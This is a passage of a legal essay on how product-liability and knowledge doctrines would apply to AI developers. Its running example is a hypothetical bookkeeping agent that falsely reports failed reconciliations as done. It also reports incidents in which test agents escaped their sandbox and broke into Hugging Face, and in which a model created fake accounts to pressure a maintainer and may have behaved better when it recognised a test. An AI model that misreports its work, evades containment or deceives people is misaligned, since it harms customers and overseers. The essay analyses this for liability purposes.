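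A jury found for Lederle, but the justices ordered a new trial. They thought there was overwhelming evidence that Lederle knew enough to warn doctors by mid-November 1962, and it had kept selling the drug without a warning. They rejected the idea that a seller must warn of unknowable dangers, since such a warning "warns one of nothing". But they deemed a manufacturer to know what it could have learned from reasonably available or obtainable information that would have prompted a prudent company to act. That information includes scientific articles and complaints from a substantial number of doctors or customers.

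The justices confined *Beshada* to the circumstances that had produced it rather than overruling it, and the New Jersey Supreme Court's *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1984) confirmed that it still governed all pending asbestos cases. New Jersey therefore had one rule for asbestos and another for nearly everything else. *Feldman* gives no very satisfying reason for the difference, beyond noting that drugs can be vital to health and that asbestos companies may have had other early clues.

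*Feldman* also required the manufacturer to prove that the information was not reasonably obtainable, because the manufacturer is the expert, often does its own testing and sells the product for profit. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant should have known. Who bears the burden of proof could decide a case about model deception, where the evidence is often limited. For example, if the parties dispute whether a probe would have exposed the bookkeeping agent, the side with the burden is likely to lose.

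The town of Westport, Massachusetts, sued the manufacturer Monsanto over industrial chemicals known as PCBs. According to a digest by the law firm Nutter, a federal appeals court rejected the town's warranty claim in 2017 because the town had not shown that Monsanto knew of the health risks at the relevant time. Under the *Feldman* rule, Monsanto would have had the burden of proving that it could not have known.

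The bookkeeping developer would struggle to meet that burden, because it would have to explain why the failed matches on its own servers were not reasonably obtainable information. It could say that nobody had thought to compare them with the agent's reports, but that is a weak answer from an expert, especially after studies of other models had reported the same kind of fault.

A company that keeps selling a product is also responsible for what it should have learned after sales began. The trial judge had asked what Lederle should have known in 1960, when the child first took the drug. The justices said this was a mistake because she kept taking it until the end of 1963.

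### What reasonable testing would have found

The California Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an asbestos case. Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near people installing and removing insulation. The trial judge refused to hear evidence about what scientists could have known, but the Supreme Court majority held that the manufacturers could present it. A manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger only if the danger was known or knowable in light of the best generally recognized science of the time. By then, only a small minority of states held otherwise.

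The majority insisted that this was still stricter than negligence. A manufacturer whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings, and who reasonably decides that no warning is necessary, may have a defense to negligence but is strictly liable if the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the distinction would make much difference in practice. He proposed a different one, under which the judge should exclude evidence of what everyone else knew if the plaintiff could prove that the manufacturer actually knew of the danger.

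This rule fits asbestos better than a proprietary model. Any doctor could examine an insulation worker, but outsiders cannot search the bookkeeping agent's sessions or read its internal activity. The scientific community may know that such agents sometimes report unfinished work as done, without knowing anything about this agent. The customer's best argument would be that the danger was knowable because anyone with the developer's access could have found it by ordinary methods.

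Until 1998, Massachusetts courts presumed that a seller knew of every risk at the time of sale. The state's Supreme Judicial Court replaced that presumption in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998). Florence Vassallo had received silicone breast implants in 1977 from a company whose liabilities later passed to Baxter. Imaging in 1992 suggested that one had ruptured and the other had pinholes. PastPaperHero's *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, a student summary, adds that the surgeon who removed them found permanent scarring. Under the new rule, a manufacturer was not liable for failing to warn of a risk that was not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale, or that reasonable testing before marketing could not have revealed. Manufacturers were again held to the knowledge of an expert. The change did not help Baxter, because the jury had also found it negligent.

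The reference to testing *before* marketing matters for the bookkeeping agent. A short program can catch the false reports after release, but before release it can catch them only if the behavior occurs during a test, and a good chance of that takes about 150,000 realistic sessions. Running that many may well be reasonable for a product that will soon run 10 million a month, if the developer can generate the test sessions automatically. A court could easily find it unreasonable if somebody has to build each one by hand.

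### Two ways around the warning cases

A customer of the bookkeeping agent might not need to claim a failure to warn. Declomycin and asbestos insulation did what their makers intended, and the complaints were about side effects. A bookkeeping agent that reports a failed reconciliation as successful is not doing its job. Justice Allen Broussard, who joined the majority in *Anderson*, noted that California also allows claims that a product's design is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. In his view, a manufacturer could not avoid liability for such a claim by showing that nobody knew of the problem.

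The developer also has arguments against strict liability. The rule in *Borel* covers physical harm, but the bookkeeping customers lost money. *Feldman* also mentions an exception for some professional services. New Jersey courts had refused to hold a dentist strictly liable for a needle that broke in a patient's jaw, but did apply strict liability to a beauty salon whose permanent wave caused a rash. A court could plausibly treat an agent that replaces a human bookkeeper like either the dentist or the salon. If strict liability does not apply, the customers would have to rely on negligence, contract or misrepresentation. The expert standard would still matter in negligence, although courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

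### Was hindsight such a bad idea?

The main argument against hindsight is that a company can't sensibly be faulted for failing to disclose what nobody could have discovered. The court in *Beshada* answered that it was deciding who should bear the loss, not who was at fault. The justices thought the loss should fall on the companies that profited from the product rather than on an injured worker. They also borrowed a question from another law dean, Page Keeton, who asked why a company that must pay for a danger only a genius could have discovered should escape paying for an equally serious one that nobody could have discovered.

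Companies may be unable to bear such losses. The *Beshada* justices expected the price of each product to include the cost of insuring against unknown hazards. But the *Anderson* majority cited Wade, whose method *Beshada* had used, on how hard it is to calculate an insurance premium for an unknowable hazard. Johns-Manville sought bankruptcy protection about seven weeks after the *Beshada* ruling, but this is weak evidence about the effects of the hindsight rule, because liability for known dangers can also bankrupt a company. An article in the AEI Journal on Government and Society traced the bankruptcy to *Borel*, which held manufacturers only to what they could have foreseen.

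The California court also worried about innovation, having earlier held that drug companies would develop fewer new products if they could be held liable for risks that were unknowable at the time of sale. It also feared that if any warning were enough to avoid liability, every seller would print one too broad to be useful. The notice under many chatbots that AI can make mistakes is already almost that broad, and a small business would not learn from it to check its reconciliations.

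On the other side, the *Beshada* justices observed that an industry partly determines its own state of the art. If manufacturers spend little on safety research, fewer dangers are discoverable, and a defense based on undiscoverability rewards them for it. This is a better argument for AI than it was for asbestos. Independent doctors could and did study asbestosis, whereas much of the work on detecting deception requires access to a developer's models, conversations or computing power. (Liability can also discourage a company from testing its own product, which the justices did not consider.)

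The justices also thought that trials about knowability would be messy. Each side would hire experts to speculate about what science could have achieved in a given year, and the jury might also have to decide what it could have achieved had the industry spent more. Trials about AI could be worse, because the relevant science can change within a few months. The hindsight rule avoids these disputes by not asking whether the company did anything wrong, but the answer to that question can affect the verdict. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a defense lawyer's critique, describes a New Jersey asbestos trial in which the plaintiff gave up the advantage of *Beshada* to seek punitive damages. The jury heard the historical evidence and found for the manufacturer.

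Hindsight is a defensible basis for compensating people but a poor way to decide what a company knew. The *Beshada* justices did not claim otherwise, and calling hindsight "knowledge" mostly caused confusion.

### The European rule

A 1985 European directive made producers strictly liable for defective products, regardless of how careful they had been. Under a narrow exception called the development-risk defense, a producer could avoid liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

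Under the United Kingdom's version, the test was whether a producer of similar goods might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission took the UK to court, arguing that this introduced a negligence standard. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the statute that way. But the court interpreted the defense strictly, requiring the producer to prove that even the most advanced knowledge in any industry could not have revealed the defect. The only limit in the producer's favor was that the knowledge had to have been accessible at the time.

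This is more demanding than the American negligence standard that Choi describes, which does not expect developers to adopt cutting-edge research. In Europe, a method counts as soon as it is accessible, even if no one in the industry uses it. The defense also makes no allowance for cost. If 150,000 tests could have exposed the bookkeeping agent, the developer would have difficulty arguing that the defect was undiscoverable. The defense could still succeed for a false statement that occurs once in 10 million sessions and contradicts no record.

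Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The new directive keeps the development-risk defense but changes its timing. A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. According to the preamble, a manufacturer must show the defect was undiscoverable throughout that period. The article itself refers to the date of sale "or" the period of control, so a developer may argue that it need only show this for the date of sale. If the preamble's reading prevails, a developer that hosts its own agent could lose the defense once a suitable detection method becomes accessible, at least for harm that happens afterward.

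The directive also helps injured people prove that a product was defective. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Model deception will rarely be an obvious malfunction. But if technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that it is likely can also get a presumption, which the manufacturer may then rebut.

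Member states may keep existing rules that deny the development-risk defense. They may also introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defense altogether under the 1985 directive. A country that excluded it for AI agents would have something close to the *Beshada* rule.

But most of the bookkeeping agent's customers could not claim under the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, and it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. The directive would apply if an agent that checked a family's gas alarms hid a failed test in the same way and somebody was hurt.

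### A method that only one laboratory has

Suppose a rival laboratory has an unpublished probe that would have exposed the bookkeeping agent. That probe should not count against the developer. The European Court of Justice did not say exactly what makes knowledge accessible, but its adviser in the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it unrealistic to expect a European producer to know about the Manchurian study, and a rival's secret probe is even harder to find out about. The probe would not be generally recognized science under *Anderson* either. The result would be the same under *Feldman* unless the rival offered to license the probe, in which case a court might call it reasonably obtainable.

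The answer should be different if the developer invented the probe itself and did not use it on this agent. A developer with better methods than its competitors should be held to know what those methods would have shown. It might argue that its own secret method is not part of the accessible state of knowledge. But the European judges were deciding what knowledge an injured person may plead against a particular producer, and a producer plainly has access to its own research. In *Feldman*, the justices likewise referred to the defendant's "superior expertise".

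Some cases fall in between. A paper may describe a probe without releasing the training data, and an expert team might need months to reproduce it. A published method can also be usable by the developer but not by a deployer that rents the model over the internet, because the deployer usually cannot read the model's internal activity.

Under these rules, a laboratory that develops a detection method raises the standard it is held to, and publishing the method raises the standard for its competitors too. If most laboratories kept their methods secret, the accessible state of the art would lag well behind what the leading laboratories can do.

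### A hazard that changes with each version

Asbestos fibers of a given type were as harmful in 1965 as in 1935, so each new study of that type gave manufacturers evidence about all their products containing it, past and future. But training can change a model's behavior from one version to the next. A study of the May version of the bookkeeping agent is evidence about the November version, but by then the fault may have become rarer, become more common, or disappeared.

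Asbestos products also differed in how dangerous they were, which weakens the contrast. In a later case about an insulator named Russel Migues, the Fifth Circuit refused to treat *Borel* as proof that all asbestos products are unreasonably dangerous. In 1994 the New Jersey Supreme Court likewise held that an appeals court had wrongly relied on *Beshada* for the rule that every asbestos product without a warning is defective. By the same reasoning, a customer harmed by the November version of an agent would have to show that this version was defective, and proof that the May version misreported results would not be enough.

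Declomycin is a closer comparison than asbestos because it was a newer member of a family of drugs with a known side effect. The regulator thought there was too little evidence about Declomycin itself, but the justices in *Feldman* found that its maker, Lederle, knew enough, partly because the company had proposed a warning for every tetracycline it sold. A developer that has found false success reports in one version of its agent would likewise have trouble explaining why it assumed the next version was free of them.

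The bookkeeping developer also has less excuse for not checking than those manufacturers had. Lederle's expert said that permanent teeth developing in 1959 would take two and a half years to come through, and asbestosis could take decades to appear. The developer can rerun its old tests on a new version before releasing it, and look for the same fault in the first month's sessions. The European directive also treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change was made by a software update. After a large enough update, the developer can no longer rely on what it could have discovered about the old version, and has to prove its defense again for the new one.

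## Is knowing that models can deceive the same as knowing that this one does?

Under the expert standard from the asbestos cases, a court would presume that the bookkeeping agent's developer had read the studies of other models that claimed to finish work they had not done. But the developer has never seen its own agent hide a failed reconciliation. Whether it should have foreseen the 200 false reports a month depends on how broadly the court defines the risk. The reports were foreseeable if the risk is that an AI model might deceive somebody, but not if the risk is that this agent would report success after a failed match once in 50,000 sessions.

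### How the wording decides the case

A lawyer can make an accident seem unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. Rane gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Rane suggests that the car's software may have learned nothing about jaywalkers, or may only have failed to learn about red-headed ones. Every carmaker can foresee that people jaywalk, but if the court asks about red-headed jaywalkers, the company can say that nobody would have thought to test for them.

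Two British cases from the 1960s came out differently largely because the courts described the foreseeable harm at different levels of generality. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that the explosion was only an unusual way of causing them. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals. A minute or two later the lid reacted to the heat, and the eruption burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal thought a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the man lost. If the judges had asked whether burns from molten chemicals were foreseeable, he would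 probably have won. The American Law Institute concedes in its influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts* that no rule can fix the right level of generality.

A workable test for AI, which courts have not adopted, is whether a careful developer would have known from the description what to look for. An engineer who hears only that models sometimes deceive people has nothing in particular to test, but one who hears that agents sometimes report a failed step as done can compare the agent's reports with the record of its steps. A short program is enough to do this for the bookkeeping agent. The developer does not have to predict how often the deception will happen or whom it will harm.

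On this test, the false reports were foreseeable by the autumn of 2026, because several published studies had found the same fault in other agents. A kind of deception that nobody had yet described would not have been foreseeable, even though it also involves a model deceiving people.

### The argument for a broad description

Rane would start more broadly, arguing that developers know to expect surprising behavior from their models and customers do not. Training also leaves every model different, so developers can find out what a model has learned only by testing it. A developer that has not tested its model can therefore claim to be surprised by almost anything. Rane proposes that courts treat AI behavior as "foreseeably unforeseeable". They would presume that a model may act in ways no person would, unless the developer rebutted this with evidence about its own model.

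Rane compares the presumption to *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself when the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In both cases, the defendant has most of the information. To rebut the presumption, a developer could publish a detailed analysis of its model's behavior, including the ways it might mislead an ordinary customer. It could also show that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of real uses, and that nobody had removed unfavorable results. Rane wants outsiders to be able to check the data and code, and wants a fresh review before anyone uses the model for a new purpose.

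This answer works well against a developer that tested nothing, but less well against one that tested and missed something. Even an independent laboratory running the bookkeeping developer's 3,000 tests on a perfectly representative sample would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing a false report. Rane does not specify how large the sample must be, so it is unclear whether the presumption would excuse that developer. If no realistic amount of testing is enough, the presumption amounts to strict liability.

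Rane's point about differences between models also supports both sides of this question. Rates of deception in the AgentDecept benchmark varied widely between models. A developer that reads those figures learns that agents can deceive, but very little about how often its own agent does.

### Duty, breach and shares of fault

Defenders of the broad description are right about duty, but they still have to show breach. The California Supreme Court separated the two in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Company* (2011). A supermarket's truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat, and a pickup driver veered off the road, hit the truck and died. The court decided whether the trucker owed a duty by asking only whether people who stop beside freeways can generally foresee a collision. It left the details of this stop to the jury, which had found both drivers negligent and put 90% of the fault on the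 pickup driver.

A California court could easily hold that developers of agents owe customers a duty to guard against false reports, because the general risk is well known. The jury would then decide whether the developer had tested enough and whether more testing would have made a difference. It might also assign some fault to a deployer that switched off an alert about failed matches, or to a business that never looked at its bank statements.

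Rane objects to AI companies shifting blame onto their users, and writes that a Florida jury found this unconvincing in a recent case about Tesla's Autopilot. That is only partly right, because the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla, although it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The jury could not have reached that verdict if foreseeability alone settled every question of liability.

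### What an employer has to know about an employee

Employers face a similar question when a worker harms an outsider. An employer is liable for negligent supervision only if it knew, or should have known, that this particular employee was prone to the sort of conduct that caused the harm, and knowing that some bookkeepers steal does not meet that test.

The New York Court of Appeals applied this rule in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). Andrew Caspersen, who worked for a subsidiary of the investment bank PJT, persuaded the foundation to put about $25 million into a fictitious investment. The foundation alleged that he had earlier diverted a fee of roughly $8 million owed to his employer, and that the firm had noticed the missing money but did not investigate it properly. The court let the claim proceed because, if the allegations were true, the firm had enough warning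 that he was prone to fraud, even if nobody there knew about the foundation's money.

So the rule requires notice about the particular person, but that notice can come from fairly different conduct, as when a diverted fee puts an employer on notice of an investment fraud. The rule also covers constructive knowledge, so an employer that sees something odd is responsible for what a proper inquiry would have turned up. If the bookkeeping developer had received one complaint that the agent wrongly reported a reconciliation as successful, and had closed the complaint as user error, it would be in much the same position as PJT.

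A model is not an employee, and no court has to treat it as one, but two differences make the developer's position worse than an employer's. A firm that catches one dishonest bookkeeper learns nothing about the others, whereas every session of the bookkeeping agent runs on the same model, so one confirmed false report is evidence about all 10 million sessions a month. The developer also trained the agent, while an employer usually hires adults whose character is already formed. If training rewarded the agent for claiming success, the developer has records that could have revealed it.

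### Knowing that somebody is cheating

Courts have been stricter about specifics when the defendant provided a service that somebody else misused. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweler showed that many of the supposed Tiffany goods on eBay were counterfeit and that eBay knew this in general. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that eBay was not liable for helping the counterfeiters infringe Tiffany's trademark unless it knew which listings were fake. eBay took down the ones that Tiffany reported. (The court added that a company may not look away to avoid learning about particular listings.)

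The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding it. They alleged that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The justices unanimously held that these allegations did not show that the companies had knowingly given substantial assistance to the attack.

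In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), even specific knowledge was not enough for liability. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, notices that traced copyright infringement to particular subscribers, and Cox kept some of those subscribers connected. The Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement, meaning that it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

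These cases should not usually excuse a developer from responsibility for a deception it knows about only as a statistic. The developer of the bookkeeping agent made the product that produces the false reports, whereas eBay did not make the fake jewelry, and the sellers who did were wrongdoers whom Tiffany could also sue. The developer is closer to the polio vaccine's manufacturer in *Davis v. Wyeth*, which had to warn people even though it could not know which of them the vaccine would infect.

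The service cases would fit better if a deployer had told the agent to hide failed reconciliations from the deployer's customers. The developer would then have supplied a tool that someone else used to cheat, and knowing in general that deployers sometimes do this would probably not make the developer liable for helping.

### What OpenAI knew before July

The best-documented dispute about a developer's knowledge involves experimental models under test rather than a released product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part without the safeguards that OpenAI uses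 in its public services. The agents were trying to find answers to the tests, not to mislead customers, so the case is mainly about containment, but it is useful here because OpenAI published what its staff had noticed beforehand.

In late May, an internal team saw that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI closed off the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

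In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks. Ignoring a sign requires having seen it, which suggests actual knowledge or at least recklessness, whereas a company that missed the signs can only have constructive knowledge, and only if it should have been paying attention.

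Bonta also alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports instead that the company's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and that its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified the platform. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16. In both accounts, OpenAI found out days after the break-in ended.

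The company's statements about the early signs are not quite consistent either. In the August post, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some of them "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could". A plaintiff would prefer "should", because it comes close to admitting that OpenAI had a duty to react, not just an opportunity.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular. But some of its staff knew that agents in its tests were getting online without permission, and this was specific enough to tell engineers what to watch for. A break-in at some outside company was a foreseeable next step. OpenAI can answer that it did respond in early July, and that the agents then got out through another flaw that was previously unknown. It also reports that the leaders in charge of the response did not grasp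 what the message board meant. (Whether they are deemed to know what the May team knew is a question of imputed knowledge.)

OpenAI also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. The company calculates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is strong evidence that OpenAI could have found out in time, although the August version may partly reflect what the company learned from the incident.

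Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A long series of similar incidents can turn a general worry into notice of a particular fault, but only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before July 11 bear on whether it should have foreseen the attack.

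### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Knowledge plays a different role in each of California's two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and courts generally do not require proof that a business knew it was doing wrong under that law. The other is for public nuisance, which means interference with rights that the whole community shares. In a 2017 lead paint case, a California appeals court based nuisance liability on the fact that companies promoted the paint for use inside homes when they knew of the hazard. If a court applies that approach to OpenAI, it will have to decide which hazard the company must have known about.

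The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a state computer-crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to do so. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Even if that is true, OpenAI can argue that it did not knowingly cause access to Hugging Face, much as eBay did not know which rings were fake.

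The nonprofit also cites a California statute, in force since January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". This prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't treat the company as having known something it didn't. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit". It replied to California that the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a risky defense on foreseeability, because if every major lab has identified a danger, at least that general kind of danger is foreseeable.

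The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits made the broadest allegation when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies "know these systems do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". All five would find this hard to deny. The plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order about future conduct. General knowledge of a continuing danger helps more in getting an injunction than in winning compensation for a particular victim. The bookkeeping agent's customers could quote the same sentence, but they would still have to prove that the developer took too little care over false reports.

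Some suits do concern released products. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, mentions one that Florida's attorney general filed in June, accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. Many ordinary products, such as kitchen knives, could harm consumers, so Florida's case will be stronger if it can show that OpenAI knew which of its chatbot's behaviors were harmful and in what kinds of conversation they occurred.

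### When an incident becomes notice about the next model

An incident in the UK AI Security Institute's testing came closer to deception. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. For the test, it had given the model internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

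The institute published its analysis in October, after replaying the scenario many times. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This makes the incident harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. Once Anthropic had these results, it knew that Mythos 5 would deceive a stranger under some conditions. This was knowledge about a particular model and kind of conduct, similar to what PJT allegedly knew about Caspersen.

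Results from a model tested without safeguards are weaker evidence about the version customers use, which has them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran a new test in which its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. A developer can reasonably rely on a measurement like that, but it cannot just assume that its safeguards work, and a safeguard against hacking may do nothing to prevent false bookkeeping.

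The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. This could mean that Anthropic fixed the fault, or that the newer models behaved better because they recognized the test. Until somebody runs a test that the models do not recognize, Anthropic should treat the July incident as notice about its newer models too, much as Lederle's knowledge of other tetracyclines counted as notice about Declomycin.

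Competitors learned about Mythos 5 later and have less reason to think that the finding applies to them. An expert in the field would have read the October analysis, so a court could presume that Google's and OpenAI's engineers knew of it from then on. Although they did not train Mythos 5, the analysis gives them reason to check whether their own agents will invent identities to get a stranger's cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Once several laboratories have found the same fault, a developer that has not looked for it can hardly claim that it seemed limited to other developers' models.

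Notice should also be able to expire. If the May version of the bookkeeping agent hid failed reconciliations, 3,000 clean tests would not clear the November version, because the May version passed the same number despite the fault. Comparing the new version's success messages with its actual matches for a month would be much better evidence.

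## When does avoiding the facts count as knowing them?

Suppose an engineer offers to write a short program that compares a month of the bookkeeping agent's success messages with its actual matches, and a manager who expects bad news turns the offer down. The company still does not know that its agent hides failed reconciliations, but it has now chosen not to find out. In criminal law, this is called willful blindness and is treated as knowledge. It is far more serious than constructive knowledge because it can support a conviction under a statute that punishes only knowing conduct.

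### The driver who did not look

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the conviction of a man who drove 110 pounds of marijuana from Mexico into the United States. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had asked Jewell whether he wanted to buy marijuana, and had offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. The drugs were in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. Jewell testified that he did not know they were there, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment, had reason to think it held marijuana, and avoided finding out so that he could deny responsibility if caught.

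The statutes punished people who "knowingly" imported or possessed drugs. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". They convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they aren't absolutely certain of. The judges also worried that drug couriers would take full advantage of a rule that excused them for not looking.

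They relied on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* for the linguistic point. Under that section, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists knows it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The drafters presented this as their treatment of willful blindness, but the section does not mention avoidance. A traveler who thinks a locked suitcase very probably contains drugs therefore knows about the drugs under the Code, even if he has no way to open it.

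Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, objected in dissent that the jurors had not heard either half of the Code's test. He gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico who carries home a gift-wrapped package from his mother and deliberately doesn't find out what is inside. The child is innocent unless he is aware that the package very probably contains drugs. Kennedy also feared that jurors would convict a man who sincerely believed the car was clean, just because a reasonable man would have inspected it. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, meets both objections. It requires awareness of a high probability as well as deliberate avoidance, and it protects a defendant who actually believed otherwise or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

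### The copied fryer

The leading case on willful blindness is a civil patent dispute over a deep fryer. In the late 1980s the French company SEB invented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool, and obtained an American patent in 1991. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed anyone's patent, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying the fryer did not infringe any patent he had found. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam that month.

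SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe SEB's patent. Inducement requires knowing that the customers are infringing. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, thought it was enough that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent.

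In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's test but upheld the verdict, with one dissent. It held that willful blindness requires a defendant to personally believe that the fact is highly probable and to take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Federal Circuit's test was too loose on both requirements, since a known risk can fall well short of a high probability, and indifference to a risk is not an effort to avoid learning about it.

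The justices thought the jury could easily have found both elements. Pentalpha's president, John Sham, had researched the market, and his company evidently thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Sham was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no American patent markings, so the lack of markings on the Hong Kong fryer was no reassurance. The justices found his silence to the lawyer even more telling, because they could think of no motive for it except to create "a claim of plausible deniability".

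A reckless manufacturer, by contrast, would have realized there was a substantial risk of a patent and sold the fryer anyway, without trying to stay ignorant. A negligent one would never have thought about patents, although a careful company would have. All three manufacturers would have sold the same fryer without knowing about the patent, but they differ in what they suspected and why they did not find out.

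The Congressional Research Service notes that this was the first time the Supreme Court had held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and that the standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy, by then a justice, again dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also thought the doctrine was unnecessary in this case, because knowledge does not require certainty and a jury could perhaps have inferred knowledge from the same facts.

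### What the defendant believed at the time

A company accused of willful blindness may argue that a reasonable person could have read the warning signs differently. The Supreme Court made that argument much weaker in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). The case concerned the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance, and reckless disregard.

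Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had to bill government health programs at no more than their "usual and customary" prices. Both offered discounts to the public but reported their higher retail prices. According to the plaintiffs, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, while reporting prices as high as $108. In emails, SuperValu executives called their discount program a "stealthy approach." The lower courts had ruled for the chains because "usual and customary" could reasonably have meant retail prices, whether or not the chains believed it did.

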